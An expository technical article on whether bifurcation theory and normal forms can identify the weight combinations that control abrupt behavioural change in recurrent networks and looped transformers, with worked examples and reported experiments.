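# Can bifurcation theory tell us which parameters steer abrupt behavioural change in trained models?

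## Bifurcations, normal forms and the two roles of a network's weights

Bifurcation theory studies how the long-run behaviour of a system can change qualitatively when some quantity in its equations passes a critical value. For example, a thin ruler squeezed between two hands stays straight under light pressure, but bows out to one side at a certain load. Henri Poincaré named such changes bifurcations in 1885. Much of the theory's appeal is that, near a threshold, a system with thousands of variables usually behaves like a system with one or two. A change of coordinates then turns its equations into one of a few short formulas, called normal forms. A normal form has very few adjustable parameters, and the whole change depends on them.

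Artificial neural networks change abruptly too. During training, a network's error can stay nearly constant for a long time and then drop within a few steps, and a trained network can switch from one answer to the opposite one when its input shifts slightly. If such a change is a bifurcation, a handful of combinations of the network's weights should control it, even though there may be billions of weights, and bifurcation theory offers a method for finding those combinations. Applying the method requires first deciding which of the network's quantities evolve and which stay fixed, and the weights can belong to either group.

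### States, controls and stability

A neural network's weights are its adjustable numbers. The network combines an input with the weights to produce intermediate numbers, called activations, and from these an output. A loss function measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones on a set of examples. Training lowers the loss by gradient descent, which calculates how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, moves all the weights a short step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, and repeats. Each step is w → w − η∇L(w), where L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient, and η, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. Many training recipes add a penalty on large weights to the loss, a form of regularisation.

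A dynamical system is a rule for how some quantities, called state variables, change over time. Its control parameters stay fixed while the state evolves, or something outside the system changes them slowly. The rule may be a differential equation, which gives the state's rate of change at each instant, or a map x → f(x, α), which gives the next state from the current state x and the control parameters α.

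A fixed point of a map is a state that the map sends to itself. Whether nearby states approach it depends on its multipliers, the eigenvalues of the map's derivative at that point. A small displacement along an eigenvector with multiplier λ is multiplied by λ at each step. If all multipliers are below one in absolute value, small displacements die out and the point is stable. They die out faster when the multipliers are closer to zero. A multiplier of 0.5 shrinks a displacement about a thousandfold in ten steps, while a multiplier of 0.99 takes nearly 700. For differential equations, the corresponding condition is that every eigenvalue has a negative real part (Proverbio, Katz and Giordano, 2025, *Robustness and resilience of dynamical networks in biology and epidemiology*, appendix).

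A bifurcation is a qualitative change in long-run behaviour as a control parameter passes a critical value. The Cambridge textbook chapter *Analytical Methods* defines two maps as qualitatively the same if some continuous, invertible distortion of the state space carries the trajectories of one onto those of the other. A parameter value is a bifurcation point if values arbitrarily close to it give a map that is not the same in this sense. By the Grobman–Hartman theorem, a map near a fixed point is equivalent to its linear part if no multiplier has size one or equals zero. Under these conditions, a small change in the controls moves the fixed point only slightly. Local bifurcations can therefore happen only where some multiplier has size one, which means it equals +1 or −1 or belongs to a complex pair on the unit circle.

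### Five normal forms

*Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations* (Hazelden and Shea-Brown, 2026), a study of learning in recurrent networks, lists five normal forms for maps with one control parameter μ. With the signs used in the table, the new stable behaviour appears when μ rises above zero.

| Bifurcation | One step of the map | Critical multiplier | As μ rises past zero |
|---|---|---|---|
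| Fold (saddle-node) | x → x + μ − x² | +1 | Two fixed points appear at ±√μ; the upper one is stable |
| Transcritical | x → (1 + μ)x − x² | +1 | The fixed points 0 and μ cross and exchange stability |
| Pitchfork | x → (1 + μ)x − x³ | +1 | 0 loses stability; stable fixed points appear at ±√μ |
| Flip | x → −(1 + μ)x + x³ | −1 | 0 loses stability; the state alternates between √μ and −√μ |
| Neimark–Sacker | x → R[(1 + μ)x − ‖x‖²x], with x in the plane and R a rotation by a fixed angle | a complex pair | The origin loses stability; the state circles on a ring of radius √μ |

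At μ = 0.01, the fold has fixed points at 0.1 and −0.1, with multipliers 0.8 and 1.2, so the upper one attracts and the lower one repels. As μ decreases, they approach each other, meet at zero and vanish. At μ = −0.01 no fixed point remains, and every step reduces x by at least 0.01. A state that starts above zero still spends about thirty steps (roughly π/√0.01) near where the fixed points were, then moves away and does not return.

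The Neimark–Sacker bifurcation is less intuitive, but it also occurs in trained networks. In *Dynamical phase selection controls compute scaling in looped transformers*, Kim (2026) trained small looped transformers to report whether a numerical input, the evidence, was positive or negative. Transformers are the type of network behind current language models, and looped ones repeatedly apply the same block of computation to their internal state. In one of Kim's networks, a complex pair of multipliers reached the unit circle when the evidence rose to 0.0386. The pair corresponded to a rotation of 0.151 radians per iteration, or one turn in about 42 iterations. The fixed point survived but no longer attracted the internal state, which wandered within bounds without settling. The state escaped only when the evidence reached about 0.05. According to the lecture slides *Bifurcations of Maps* (2019),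 the simple picture of a single ring also requires that the rotation not return the state to its starting angle after exactly one, two, three or four steps.

A system can bifurcate without any abrupt change in what an observer measures, so not every entry in the table describes a jump. Kuehn (2018), in *A Mathematical Framework for Critical Transitions*, sorted the normal forms for differential equations by whether a state that slowly follows a stable branch jumps away from it at the bifurcation. At a fold it does. At a pitchfork it does only in the "subcritical" version, where the cubic term has the opposite sign to the one in the table and the two side branches are unstable, so the state has no stable branch nearby once zero stops attracting. In the table's version, the state moves away from zero continuously, as √μ, so the change is steep at first but has no gap. The transcritical form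 also allows a jump, because the state runs away if a small disturbance pushes it to the wrong side.

### Codimension, and why so few variables matter

The codimension of a bifurcation is the number of control parameters one must tune to reach it in a typical, or "generic", system. A generic system has no symmetries or coincidences that an arbitrarily small change would destroy. Folds, flips and Neimark–Sacker bifurcations have codimension one. For equilibria of differential equations, the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Codimension-two bifurcations* lists only two codimension-one bifurcations, the fold and the Hopf, which is the continuous-time relative of Neimark–Sacker.

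Hazelden and Shea-Brown, like many authors, count the pitchfork and the transcritical bifurcation among the codimension-one cases because their normal forms contain one parameter. But the pitchfork also requires a mirror symmetry, and the transcritical requires a fixed point that exists at every parameter value. Proverbio and colleagues break the pitchfork's symmetry by adding a tiny constant to the equation, giving dx/dt = 0.0005 + px − x³. One branch then runs smoothly through the critical region, and the other two equilibria appear separately, in a fold at p ≈ 0.012. Kim notes that the looped transformers' architecture has no symmetry that would preserve a pitchfork, and the experiments found only folds and Neimark–Sacker crossings, apart from an occasional non-generic case. Kim presents this as a classification of the models examined, not as a proof that other types cannot occur.

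Codimension also has a geometrical meaning, which is the one that matters for weights. In a space of P parameters, a codimension-one bifurcation occupies a surface of P − 1 dimensions, like a wall in a room. Near the wall, one direction, called the control direction, leads straight to it, and P − 1 independent directions run alongside it. Hazelden and Shea-Brown accordingly replace a network's P parameters with a single number μ, which is zero at the bifurcation, and P − 1 others that leave μ unchanged. The control direction is defined only once we choose how to measure the size of a weight change, because that choice determines which direction counts as straight. Codimension-one forms deserve attention even in a network with billions of weights, because a path through weight space typically crosses walls. Only by coincidence would it hit an edge where two walls meet, which is where codimension-two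 events occur.

Near a bifurcation, the dynamics of many state variables reduce to those of one or two on a low-dimensional surface in state space called the centre manifold. At the critical parameter value, a fixed point usually has one multiplier of size one, or one complex pair of that size, while the others are well below one. Displacements in the other directions therefore shrink within a few steps, bringing the state onto a curve or surface tangent to the critical direction, along which it then moves slowly. The Reduction Principle in *Analytical Methods* states that the full map near such a point is equivalent to the map on this surface combined with linear shrinking or growth in the remaining directions, so those directions can be dropped without losing any information about the bifurcation. The surface persists for nearby parameter values, so the reduction also works slightly before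 and after the bifurcation.

A change of coordinates can shorten the reduced equation further by removing any term of its power series that is not resonant. For a single multiplier λ, the term of order m is resonant only if λᵐ = λ. When λ = 1, every term is resonant, so the quadratic term seen in the fold remains. When λ = −1, the quadratic term is not resonant, since (−1)² = 1, but the cubic term is, so the flip has an x³ term and no x² term. In a pitchfork, the quadratic term is resonant, but the mirror symmetry rules it out.

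Kim's fold networks illustrate the reduction. Their internal states had between 16 and 20 dimensions, which Kim replaced near the fold with a single variable u that follows the rule u → u + gε + bu². Here ε is the distance of the evidence from its critical value, and the coefficients g and b come from derivatives of the trained network at the fold. Up to scale and sign, this rule is the first row of the table.

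### The cusp, with numbers

With two control parameters a new form becomes typical: the cusp, in which two curves of folds meet. It is easiest to see in a system that slides downhill on a landscape. Let the height of the landscape be

V(x) = x⁴/4 − ax²/2 − bx,

and let the state x move at a rate equal to minus the slope, dx/dt = −x³ + ax + b. (Zeeman, in *Catastrophe Theory* (1976), the article that made the subject popular, and Proverbio and colleagues both use the letters a and b the other way round.)

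Equilibria lie where the slope is zero, so x³ − ax − b = 0. An equilibrium is about to vanish where the curvature is also zero, so 3x² − a = 0. Substituting x = ±√(a/3) from the second equation into the first gives 27b² = 4a³. In the plane of a and b, this is a pair of curves that meet in a sharp point at the origin. Between the curves the landscape has two valleys separated by a hill, and outside them it has one valley.

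Now fix a = 1, so that the folds sit at b = ±0.385, start with b = 0.5, and lower b slowly.

| b | Upper valley | Hilltop | Lower valley | Curvature at the upper valley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.19 | none | none | 3.26 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | −1.00 | 2.00 |
| −0.3 | 0.79 | 0.34 | −1.13 | 0.86 |
| −0.38 | 0.63 | 0.52 | −1.15 | 0.19 |
| −0.5 | none | none | −1.19 | none |

The state follows the upper valley, which moves only from 1.19 to 0.63 over most of the change in b. As b passes −0.385, the valley and hilltop meet at x = 0.577 and disappear, and the state falls to the one remaining equilibrium, at −1.155. The curvature in the last column gives some warning, since it is also the rate at which the state recovers from a small push. It drops by a factor of ten between b = 0 and b = −0.38, and reaches zero at the fold.

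When b rises again, the state stays in the lower valley past the value of b at which it fell. At b = +0.385 that valley vanishes at x = −0.577, and the state jumps to x = 1.155. This dependence on the path is called hysteresis. At b = 0, the system rests at x = +1 if b has been falling from a high value and at x = −1 if b has been rising from a low one, so a and b alone do not determine its state.

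Random disturbances narrow the loop. The hill between the valleys is 0.25 high at b = 0 but only 0.025 high at b = −0.3, measured from the bottom of the upper valley, so a noisy system may well cross before the fold. In the extreme case, which Zeeman calls Maxwell's convention, the state always sits in the deeper valley. It still jumps, but it does so at b = 0 in both directions, so there is no hysteresis.

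Zeeman calls b the normal factor, since it pushes the state up or down, and a the splitting factor, since it determines whether there are two valleys to jump between. If a is negative, the state changes smoothly as b varies over any range. Raising a from −1 to 1 leads to a state near +1 if b is held at 0.01, but near −1 if b is held at −0.01. Zeeman calls this sensitivity "divergence" and lists it with four other marks of a cusp: two distinct modes of behaviour, sudden jumps between them, hysteresis, and a middle range that the system never occupies. He advises anyone who finds one of the five to look for the rest. Zeeman went on to apply the cusp to frightened dogs and stock-market crashes.

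### Thom's classification and its assumptions

The fold and the cusp are the first two entries in a classification of the ways the valleys and hilltops of a landscape can merge or vanish. The French mathematician René Thom, whose book on the subject appeared in 1972, founded catastrophe theory on this classification. There are seven such ways if no more than four controls shape the landscape. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Thom catastrophes* states that a generic four-parameter family of functions is stable and that, near a critical point, it behaves like one of seven standard cases, up to sign and a change of variable.

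| Form | Controls | State variables involved | Core of the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold | 1 | 1 | x³ |
| Cusp | 2 | 1 | x⁴ |
| Swallowtail | 3 | 1 | x⁵ |
| Butterfly | 4 | 1 | x⁶ |
| Hyperbolic umbilic | 3 | 2 | x³ + y³ |
| Elliptic umbilic | 3 | 2 | x³ − xy² |
| Parabolic umbilic | 4 | 2 | x²y + y⁴ |

As the third column shows, only one or two state variables take part, however many the system has. The rest contribute plain quadratic terms and can be left out.

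The theorem's strength depends on strong assumptions. It applies only to systems that move downhill on a smooth potential. In such a system, the matrix of derivatives at an equilibrium is symmetric, so its eigenvalues are real and the system cannot rotate around the equilibrium. The theorem therefore does not cover Neimark–Sacker bifurcations. Zeeman conceded this limit for the brain, saying that the seven forms cover jumps between states of rest but that the rules for jumps between cycles were not yet known.

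The family of landscapes must also be typical. A built-in symmetry can produce a pitchfork with a single control. The pitchfork is the slice b = 0 through a cusp and is not itself on the list.

Finally, the critical point must have finite codimension. The function V(x, y) = x² fails this condition because its graph is a trough whose floor is level in the y direction. An arbitrarily small perturbation can put any number of dips in that floor, so no finite set of controls describes all the possibilities. A typical four-parameter family contains no such trough, but a landscape with a special structure may contain many.

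Even where all of this holds, the theorem guarantees only that the system looks like a cusp after some change of variable. It does not identify a and b with quantities that one can measure or adjust. Researchers have to work out that correspondence from the equations of the particular system, or guess it.

### Three ways to assign the roles in a network

A recurrent network or looped transformer repeatedly applies the same function to its activations, x → f(x, θ), with the weights θ fixed throughout the run. The activations are the state, and the weights and any input held constant during the run are control parameters. In Kim's experiments, the weights stayed fixed after training, and the evidence served as the control parameter.

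The smallest recurrent network illustrates how weights act as controls. It has one activation x and two weights, w and b, and follows the rule x → tanh(wx + b), where tanh is an S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1. With w = 2 and b = −0.4, there are two stable fixed points, and a run that starts at x = 1 settles at 0.873. If w is lowered to 1.5 with b unchanged, the same start leads to −0.949, because the upper fixed point vanishes in a fold when w passes about 1.81. Lowering b to −0.55 with w still at 2 would also destroy the upper fixed point. The folds form a curve in the plane of w and b, so asking which weights steer the change can be read as asking which combined change of w and b crosses that curve soonest.

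During training, the weights are the state of an iterated map, gradient descent, which updates them by w → w − η∇L(w). The control parameters are the data, the learning rate η and the strength of the regularisation, all set by the person running the training. The learning rate is a control parameter in the strict sense, because changing it can change whether a minimum attracts. Near a minimum where the loss has curvature λ, each step multiplies a displacement from the minimum by 1 − ηλ. If λ is 10, the minimum attracts as long as η is below 0.2. At 0.2 the multiplier is −1, which is the condition for a flip bifurcation.

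For regularisation, take a network with two weights whose output is their product uv, a target y = 1, and a penalty of strength c:

L(u, v) = ½(uv − 1)² + ½c(u² + v²).

When c is above 1, the only minimum is u = v = 0, where the network has learned nothing. As c falls below 1, the origin loses stability and two minima appear at u = v = ±√(1 − c). At c = 0.75, both weights are 0.5 or both are −0.5, and the output is 0.25. If the steps are very small and both weights equal s, training follows ds/dt = (1 − c)s − s³. This is a pitchfork, which persists because reversing the signs of both weights leaves the output unchanged. Without the penalty, the minima form the whole curve uv = 1, along which the loss is constant, and Thom's theorem excludes this kind of trough.

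In this second assignment the initial weights are a starting state, not a control. Kim trained fifteen looped transformers, from three random initialisations at each of five settings of the training data, which differed in how often the evidence disappeared partway through a trial. All fifteen answered every test question correctly, but at each data setting the three initialisations did not all lead to the same kind of bifurcation. Changing the data setting for a given initialisation changed the kind only twice. Ten further initialisations at one data setting gave five networks with folds, one with a Neimark–Sacker bifurcation, one whose two stable answers persisted at every evidence level tested, and three with a single stable state. These were tiny networks on one easy task, but the results are what one would expect if the training loss has many minima and the initialisation affects which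 one training reaches more than a modest change in the data does.

Whether to use Thom's theorem or the normal forms for maps also depends on which role the weights play. When the weights are the changing state, as in training, gradient descent with small steps moves downhill on the loss, so Thom's theorem at least addresses the right kind of system. When the weights are fixed parameters and the activations of a recurrent network are the state, the activations generally do not move downhill on any landscape. Kim traces the rotation in the looped transformers to the way the learned weight matrices combine, and such systems require the broader list of normal forms, which includes the flip and Neimark–Sacker forms.

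An ordinary forward pass sends the input once through a fixed number of layers, each with its own weights. Nothing is iterated, so there is no long-run behaviour and no fixed point to lose stability. If the activation functions are smooth, the output depends smoothly on the weights, and although it may rise very steeply at some point, a steep slope is not a bifurcation. There are two ways to bring dynamics back. One is to treat depth as time and each layer as a step, although the map then differs from step to step and stops after a few dozen. The other is to feed the outputs back in, as a language model does when it writes a text word by word. The text so far is then the state, and the weights are again the controls. But this state is a string of discrete symbols, usually chosen partly at random, so the derivatives that define multipliers do not carry over without further work.

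Asking which weights steer an abrupt change has a direct meaning only when the weights are controls of a running system. In the one-neuron network, someone can shift w, hold it there, and watch the activation settle at a different value. During training, however, the weights are the system's state. If c = 0.75 and both weights are at 0.5, pushing u up to 0.6 leaves the loss landscape unchanged, and further training brings u back to 0.5. At the pitchfork, the weights move along a special direction, the line u = v, but c steers the event. For a single forward pass, it is sensible to ask which weights affect the output most, but this is a question about sensitivity and involves no critical value.

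A recurrent network's weights play both roles during training. Hazelden and Shea-Brown describe a cycle in which the network runs for a number of steps from each of several starting states, a loss is computed from the resulting trajectories, and gradient descent then updates the weights. The weights are controls for the fast dynamics of each run and state variables in the slow dynamics of training. Kuehn's framework treats systems of this type in continuous time, with fast variables, slow variables, and a limit in which the slow variables act as parameters for the fast ones. A sudden drop in the loss could then arise in two ways. The slowly changing weights may have carried the running network across one of its own bifurcations, or one arrangement of weights may have become unstable under training, so that the weights moved to another. The weights act as controls of the drop only in the first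 case.

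## The case that normal forms single out the controlling weight direction

The most ambitious answer concerns recurrent networks and looped transformers, whose weights stay fixed while the activations evolve. When such a network is close to a codimension-one bifurcation, one combination of its weights determines, to first order, whether the abrupt change happens, and a short calculation gives that combination. Hazelden and Shea-Brown make the stronger claim that, close to the bifurcation, the same combination also dominates how the activations respond to any weight change, and so determines which way gradient descent moves the weights.

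The first part of this view predates its use on neural networks. Dobson (1993) developed it in *Computing a Closest Bifurcation Instability in Multidimensional Parameter Space* for engineers who must keep a system such as a power grid away from a bifurcation while many parameters drift at once.

### The normal to a fold surface

Let h be the activations, θ the vector of all P weights and biases, and h → F(h, θ) one step of the network. Suppose the network is exactly at a fold for some θ, with its critical fixed point at h\*. The matrix J = ∂F/∂h at that point then has an eigenvalue equal to one. The state drifts slowly along the corresponding right eigenvector r, which satisfies Jr = r. The corresponding left eigenvector l satisfies lᵀJ = lᵀ.

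Now change the weights by a small amount δθ that keeps the network on the fold surface. The critical fixed point moves by some δh. Since it is still a fixed point, δh must equal the resulting change in F, which to first order means

δh = J δh + (∂F/∂θ) δθ.

Multiplying from the left by lᵀ turns the first term on the right into lᵀδh, which cancels the left-hand side and leaves

lᵀ(∂F/∂θ) δθ = 0.

Every small move along the surface satisfies this equation, so the vector n = lᵀ∂F/∂θ, which has one entry per weight, is perpendicular to the surface.

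A weight change δθ adds (∂F/∂θ)δθ to the activations at every step. Most of this addition decays quickly because the other multipliers are well below one. Multiplying by the left eigenvector lᵀ extracts the part that persists.

The normal form follows from the same ingredients. Write the state near the fold as h\* + ur, and scale l so that lᵀr = 1. The slow variable u then obeys

u → u + n·δθ + qu²,

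where q is half the second derivative of F along r, projected with l. Up to scale and sign, this is the fold's normal form with n·δθ in the place of μ. Weight changes also alter the coefficients of u and u², but near the fold u is only of the order of √μ, so those alterations have a smaller effect.

The argument requires that only one multiplier equals one and that neither q nor n is zero. Dobson notes that textbooks already gave these conditions for systems with a single parameter. The new step was to treat n as a direction in a space of many parameters.

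For a standard recurrent network, h → tanh(Wh + b), the control direction n has the entry lᵢ(1 − hᵢ²) for the bias of unit i and lᵢ(1 − hᵢ²)hⱼ for the weight from unit j to unit i. The weight entries therefore form an outer product of two vectors, the bias entries and h. A network with a thousand units has a million weights, but two thousand numbers determine the direction, and one backward pass through a single step of the network computes it.

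Mapping the fold surfaces completely would be far harder than finding the normal vector at one point, which takes almost no computation. Haschke and Steil (2004), in *Input Space Bifurcation Manifolds of RNNs*, derived exact formulas for these surfaces in tanh networks, with the external inputs as controls. Their method finds the slopes 1 − hᵢ² at which a multiplier reaches the critical value, then converts the slopes into inputs. Each slope fits two activations, one positive and one negative, so each surface splits into 2ᴺ branches for N neurons. Haschke and Steil judged a complete map infeasible beyond three neurons, and at 32 neurons there would be about four billion branches.

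### One neuron, with numbers

For example, the earlier network with one activation, h → tanh(wh + b), has a fold where h = tanh(wh + b) and the multiplier w(1 − h²) equals one. With w = 2, the second condition gives h = 0.707 for the upper state, and the first then gives b = −0.533. If b falls slightly below this value, the upper state vanishes and the activation drops to about −0.987.

With a single unit, l is just 1, so the normal is

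n = (1 − h²)(h, 1) = 0.5 × (0.707, 1),

with the entry for w first. Raising either parameter moves the network away from the fold, and a unit of b counts for more than a unit of w. A move along (1, −0.707) leaves the distance to the fold unchanged to first order. A step of length 0.1 in that direction changes the distance by only about 0.0005, because the fold curve bends slightly, whereas a step of the same length along n changes it by 0.1. The sideways step still has an effect, since it shifts the critical activation from 0.707 to 0.721.

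From the earlier values w = 2 and b = −0.4, lowering b alone reaches the fold after 0.133, and lowering w alone reaches it after 0.193. The shortest route has length 0.109 and lowers w by 0.062 and b by 0.089. Dobson's iterative method finds this route by searching in any direction until a bifurcation occurs, computing the normal to the bifurcation surface there, and searching again from the original starting point along that normal. It then repeats the last two steps. In this example, a first search that lowers b alone, followed by one correction, gives a distance of 0.109. The method converges quickly when the surface is nearly flat compared with the distance to it. On a small power-grid model with two parameters, Dobson's search settled after six corrections, at a distance of 0.611.

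The response of the activation to each parameter also reveals the direction, increasingly well as the fold approaches. For w = 2:

| b | Height above the fold | Upper state | Response to b | Response to w | Ratio, w to b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.400 | 0.133 | 0.873 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.87 |
| −0.523 | 0.010 | 0.763 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 0.76 |
| −0.532 | 0.001 | 0.726 | 9.0 | 6.5 | 0.73 |

The ratio tends to 0.707, as the normal predicts, while the responses grow without limit. Rehmer and Kroll (2022), in *The effect of the forget gate on bifurcation boundaries and dynamics*, mapped the same one-neuron network for w and b between −2 and 2. They found large gradients of the state along the bifurcation boundaries and small gradients elsewhere.

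The distances to the fold given above treat a unit of w and a unit of b as equally large. If a unit of w counts as twice as large, the shortest path to the fold is along (0.177, 1), which changes almost only b. This rescaling doesn't change the surface or the moves along it.

The normal vector n is often useful for choosing which parameter to adjust when another one drifts. If b is drifting down in the one-neuron network, each 0.01 added to w lets b fall about 0.007 further before the fold. Chatterjee and Geng (2025), in *Voltage Stability of Inverter-Based Systems*, used the same kind of calculation on models of the electronic inverters that connect solar panels and batteries to a power grid. In one common type of inverter, changing a single parameter caused a fold only when that parameter was the target for active or reactive power. Other settings still changed the margin, and Chatterjee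 and Geng used the normal vector to rank the parameters by their influence on it. The target for reactive power and one gain in the current controller had the most influence. Similarly, a weight that could never cause a fold alone may still have a large entry in n.

### Bifurcations at which the fixed point survives

The fold formula does not work for a transcritical bifurcation, or for a pitchfork in a network whose permitted weight changes all preserve the symmetry. In both cases a fixed point exists for every allowed setting of the weights. If it sits at h = 0, then F(0, θ) = 0 for all θ, so ∂F/∂θ is zero there and n vanishes. What changes at the bifurcation is the stability of the fixed point, so Dobson takes the derivative of the critical multiplier λ instead:

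∂λ/∂θ = lᵀ(∂J/∂θ) r, with lᵀr = 1.

At a flip or a Neimark–Sacker bifurcation, the fixed point also survives but may move as the weights change. The quantity to differentiate is the size of the multiplier, and its derivative needs a second term for the effect of that movement on J. *Robust optimization of periodically operated nonlinear uncertain processes* (2013), a process engineering work, includes versions for repeating cycles, but their derivatives, unlike those for fixed points, are not available in symbolic form.

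Rehmer and Kroll's analysis of a gated unit provides a good example of how the control direction depends on the type of bifurcation. Their unit is a simplified version of the long short-term memory, a widely used recurrent network, and updates its state by

h → zh + (1 − z) tanh(wh + b).

The gate z lies between zero and one and depends on its own bias. When b = 0, the multiplier at h = 0 is z + (1 − z)w. It reaches +1 at w = 1 for any z, so the gate's bias is not part of the control direction there. It reaches −1 at w = −(1 + z)/(1 − z), which is about −6.4 when the gate's bias is 1. At that flip, the derivative of the multiplier is 0.27 with respect to w and 1.46 with respect to the gate's bias, so the bias is the strongest control there even though it is irrelevant to the bifurcation at w = 1. Finding the control direction therefore requires first knowing which bifurcation is near, and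 the classification by normal forms identifies it.

A single combination of weights controls a pitchfork only if the permitted weight changes preserve the symmetry. In the plain one-neuron network, the pitchfork occurs at w = 1 and b = 0, and w is the only control as long as b stays at zero. If b may vary, ∂F/∂b is 1 at the origin, so the fold formula gives a direction along b instead of zero. Starting from the pitchfork, raising w by 0.01 produces stable states at about ±0.17, while raising b by 0.01 moves the state to about 0.30. In the cusp, w is the splitting factor and b is the normal factor.

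### From the distance to the activations

So far, the direction only measures how far the network is from a bifurcation. Hazelden and Shea-Brown connect this direction to the activations during ordinary runs, in a theory they call center-manifold reduction of learning.

Suppose we run a network of N units from B starting states for T steps each and put all the resulting activations into one list of B × T × N numbers. The central object is the derivative of this list with respect to the weights, a matrix with one row per recorded activation and one column per weight. Gradient descent multiplies the errors at the recorded activations by the transpose of this matrix and subtracts the result from the weights.

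The theory approximates the matrix in three steps:

1. Replace the P weights with μ and the P − 1 combinations that leave it unchanged, as before.
2. Write each recorded state as the fixed point, plus a normal-form variable α times a fixed state direction v, plus a remainder ε. The variable α changes over time and depends on μ, while v is the critical eigenvector.
3. Apply the chain rule and keep only the part that passes through μ and α.

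The result is

∂h/∂θ ≈ (dα/dμ ⊗ v) · ∂μ/∂θ.

The first factor, dα/dμ, is the normal-form sensitivity, which measures how strongly the slow variable responds to μ at each recorded moment, with one number per moment. The second, v, distributes this response over the N units. The third, ∂μ/∂θ, is the gradient of the bifurcation parameter with respect to the weights, and at a fold it is proportional to lᵀ∂F/∂θ. In the one-neuron network at w = 2, it is (0.5, 0.707). The symbol ⊗ means every entry of one vector multiplies every entry of the other.

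For a single critical multiplier, this product has rank one, so it maps every weight change to a multiple of the same pattern of activation changes. If the approximation is good, two weight changes with equal effects on μ have nearly the same effect on the runs, and a change that doesn't affect μ has almost no effect on them. The gradient of any loss computed from those runs must also lie along ∂μ/∂θ, so the task affects only its sign and length. Hazelden and Shea-Brown tested this in networks trained on two competing tasks. At a Neimark–Sacker bifurcation, the critical directions form a plane, and the rank is two.

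### The error bound and the length of the run

The chain rule alone does not justify ignoring the terms left out in the third step. The theorem of Hazelden and Shea-Brown limits their size. Let S be the size of dα/dμ over all the recorded moments. The error, relative to the approximation itself, is at most

η + M₁/S + M₂/(mS).

The first term, η, covers cross-talk, meaning changes in the remainder ε that α causes. The centre manifold is tangent to the critical direction, so η tends to zero as the weights and the runs approach the bifurcation. In the second term, M₁ bounds how strongly ε responds to μ directly. The third term accounts for the other P − 1 weight combinations. M₂ bounds their effect on the activations, and m is the minimum length of ∂μ/∂θ in the region considered. If m is small, the weights barely affect μ, and the controlling direction is less likely to dominate.

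The last two terms shrink only because S grows. The other weight combinations have the same effects as before, but these become small compared with the effect of the bifurcation. The theorem is therefore conditional on M₁ and M₂ staying bounded as S becomes large, and it does not give their values for a given network.

S grows because the effects of a weight change accumulate over the run. If s is the sensitivity of α to μ, each step multiplies it by the current multiplier λ and adds the new direct effect c of μ on that step:

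sₜ₊₁ = λsₜ + c.

s levels off at 2c when λ = 0.5 and at 100c when λ = 0.99, though the second case takes hundreds of steps. When λ = 1, s never levels off and equals ct after t steps. Its size over a whole run of T steps then grows as T to the power 3/2, so a run four times as long has about eight times the sensitivity. At a flip bifurcation, λ = −1, so equal contributions from successive steps cancel, and contributions accumulate only if they alternate in sign along with the state.

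The starting state also matters. In the linearised pitchfork and transcritical forms, α is multiplied by 1 + μ at each step, so a run that starts exactly at α = 0 stays there and does not respond to μ. In the fold, μ is an added constant, so runs from every starting state respond to it. Hazelden and Shea-Brown computed the sensitivity of all five normal forms over 25 steps, and for some starting states near the bifurcation it exceeded ten million. After the bifurcation, runs settle onto a new stable state, which limits the growth in sensitivity.

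Whether the controlling direction dominates therefore depends on the length of the observation period. Over ten steps, if c is constant and the multiplier is no larger than one, the last state's total response is at most ten times its response to a single step's contribution. That may not be enough for the controlling direction to dominate thousands of other weight combinations.

An observer may also miss the change if the run is too short. Nakahara and Doya, in *Dynamics of Attention as Near Saddle-Node Bifurcation Behavior*, studied a single unit whose output lies between zero and one. With a self-connection of 11.11, its upper state disappears in a fold when the bias falls to −7.80. At a bias of −7.90, the unit stays on for many steps after activation and then switches off quickly, so a short run would show only the unit staying on.

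Nakahara and Doya also found that selection can bring networks close to a fold. They evolved simulated creatures, each with a small recurrent network, to search for food that appeared and disappeared. After 60 generations, the best creatures in one of the two environments they plotted had self-connections and biases close to the fold curve. In the other, where food stayed hidden for longer, the values lay inside the region with two stable states. At least in this small simulation, a network can benefit from the closeness to a bifurcation that the theorem requires.

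The growth argument also assumes a smooth network. Many networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged, so its slope jumps at zero. *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training* (Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues, 2023) proves two theorems for a class of recurrent ReLU networks. At one kind of bifurcation, where a stable state moves off to infinity as a multiplier approaches one, the gradient of the loss grows without limit. At another, where a stable state reaches the border at which a unit switches on or off, the gradient tends to zero. This second kind has no smooth counterpart, and near it there is no strongly amplified weight direction to identify.

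### Five planted bifurcations in 32-unit networks

To check the theorem numerically, Hazelden and Shea-Brown used recurrent tanh networks with 32 units and 1,056 parameters (1,024 weights and 32 biases). They built each bifurcation into the weight matrix. A small block had the critical multiplier or critical pair, and a random block had the other multipliers, which were all inside the unit circle. A random rotation then mixed the blocks so that no single unit carried the critical direction. They also added weak random coupling, which shifted the bifurcation slightly, so they located it again numerically.

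For each of the five types, they made five networks from different random seeds and examined each at 14 distances from the bifurcation, from 0.1 down to 0.0002. Every run lasted 1,024 steps, and they recorded the last six steps of two runs. This gave a derivative matrix of 384 rows and 1,056 columns, which they computed in full and compared with the prediction. The length of the runs matters because constant contributions accumulate to about ten times their single-step size if the multiplier falls short of one by 0.1, but to more than 900 times if it falls short by 0.0002.

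The table gives averages over the five seeds at the closest distance. The effective rank is roughly the number of independent directions that account for most of a matrix's strength. Hazelden and Shea-Brown calculated it for the derivative matrix multiplied by its transpose.

| Planted bifurcation | Effective rank | Relative error of the predicted derivative |
|---|---|---|
| Pitchfork | 1.04 | 0.7% |
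| Transcritical | 1.00 | 0.8% |
| Fold | 1.01 | 3.3% |
| Flip | 1.07 | 8.4% |
| Neimark–Sacker | 2.08 | 7.5% |

Although 1,056 parameters were free to vary, nearly all of the response was confined to one direction, or to two in the Neimark–Sacker networks. The prediction used the critical eigenvectors at the bifurcation and was not fitted to the measured matrix. In the Neimark–Sacker networks, sensitivity could be large even far from the bifurcation. Past the bifurcation, the state circles on a ring, so a weight change that slightly alters the rotation speed produces a growing timing error. Large sensitivity alone therefore does not show that a bifurcation is close.

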